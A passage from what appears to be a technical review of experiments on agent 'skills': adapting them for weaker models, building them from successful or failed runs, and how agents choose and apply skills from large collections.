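The researchers also measured how far the weak model's procedure was from the strong model's. They lined up the two lists of steps in order, added 1 for each unmatched step and up to 1 for each mismatched pair, and divided the lowest possible total by the combined number of steps. For example, a total of 4 for two lists of five steps each gives a distance of 0.40. The adapted skill brought the weak model closest to the strong one in seven of the eight rows. One would expect this from a skill that lists the strong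 model's steps, so it doesn't prove that those steps caused the gain.

The editing seems to have improved the skill in general, as well as fitting it to a weak model. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% on spreadsheets with the original skill and 76.5% with the one adapted for GPT-4.1 mini. It reportedly reached 81.3% with the version for GPT-5.4 mini, although 200 pass-or-fail cases can't produce that percentage. The original skills were not trained on these benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from learning what the benchmarks require.

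A test on a different benchmark, with 250 questions about tables, suggests some of the improvement carries over. GPT-4.1 mini answered 44.4% correctly with the original spreadsheet skill and 69.2% with the adapted one. GPT-5.4 mini went from 75.6% to 77.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't report how either model scored on these questions without a skill.

### What the skill was made from

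Whether a skill helps can depend on the quality of the runs it was written from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, collected successful and failed runs of the same tasks, had a language model write a skill from five of them, and had the agent retry the tasks with that skill. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, each on three sets of command-line tasks. Averaged over the six combinations, the success rate was 53.0% with no skill, 73.8% with a skill from five successes and 45.7% with a skill from five failures. Both the gain and the drop appeared in all six combinations.

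These skills came from whole tasks, like the skills that did harm in the study by Feng and colleagues. But here the agent was repeating the task that the skill described, as Reflexion did with its household games, so a very specific skill was no handicap. The researchers also chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, where guidance has the most room to help.

The form of the guidance mattered too. When the agent got cleaned-up records of the five successful runs instead of a skill, average success was only 56.8%. A web-programming task shows how the two can differ, though in this case both the records and the skill came from one successful run and four failed ones. A checkout page had to load in under 800 milliseconds, and it could request the user's profile only after identifying the user. With the records, the agent's version waited for an unrelated request to finish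 before requesting the profile, and it loaded in 915 milliseconds. The skill included an instruction to start each request as soon as the data it depended on was available, and with it the page loaded in about 712 milliseconds.

One result suggests that the wording of a skill can matter a lot. Jiang and colleagues also had skills written without telling the writing model which runs had succeeded. This should matter little when the model is given five successful runs, and the results were usually similar. But on one set of 26 tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 79.2% to 42.3%, below the 50.0% it achieved with no skill. The prompt that left out this information produced different skills from the same kind of evidence, and something in them may have misled the agent. They don't examine this case.

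The paper also tested skills from Codex runs in Gemini CLI, but it gives the results only as a chart. The test changed both the harness and the model, so it couldn't show which of the two a skill depends on.

### Finding the right skill and following it

A good skill can still fail if the agent applies it badly. Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare 528 sets of three runs, one with a skill, one with records of earlier runs and one with neither. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent ignored or misapplied it, for example by carrying over an assumption that no longer held. Some of the skills came from failed runs. Overall success was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

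In practice, an agent also has to pick a skill from a collection. The researchers put each task's correct skill among 4 to 99 others. When they asked the agents only to name the skills they would use, 70.0% of the choices were correct with five skills available and 63.7% with 100. Agents made the most mistakes when the skills were similar, as happened with similar tools in the tests of tool choice. With 100 similar skills, only 31.9% of the choices by GPT-5.4 in Codex were correct.

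When the agents carried out the tasks, the share of opened skills that were correct fell from 29.6% with five available to 3.3% with 100, while task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The share fell mostly because the agents opened more skills. With 100 available, Gemini's share was 0.7%, about what it would get by opening all 100 in two thirds of its runs and none in the rest. It still opened the correct skill in roughly 60% to 70% of runs.

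The success rate may have stayed steady because the agents found the useful instructions among the others, because related skills were good enough, or because the skills made little difference to these tasks. Running the same tasks with an empty collection would help show whether the skills mattered, but this experiment didn't do that.
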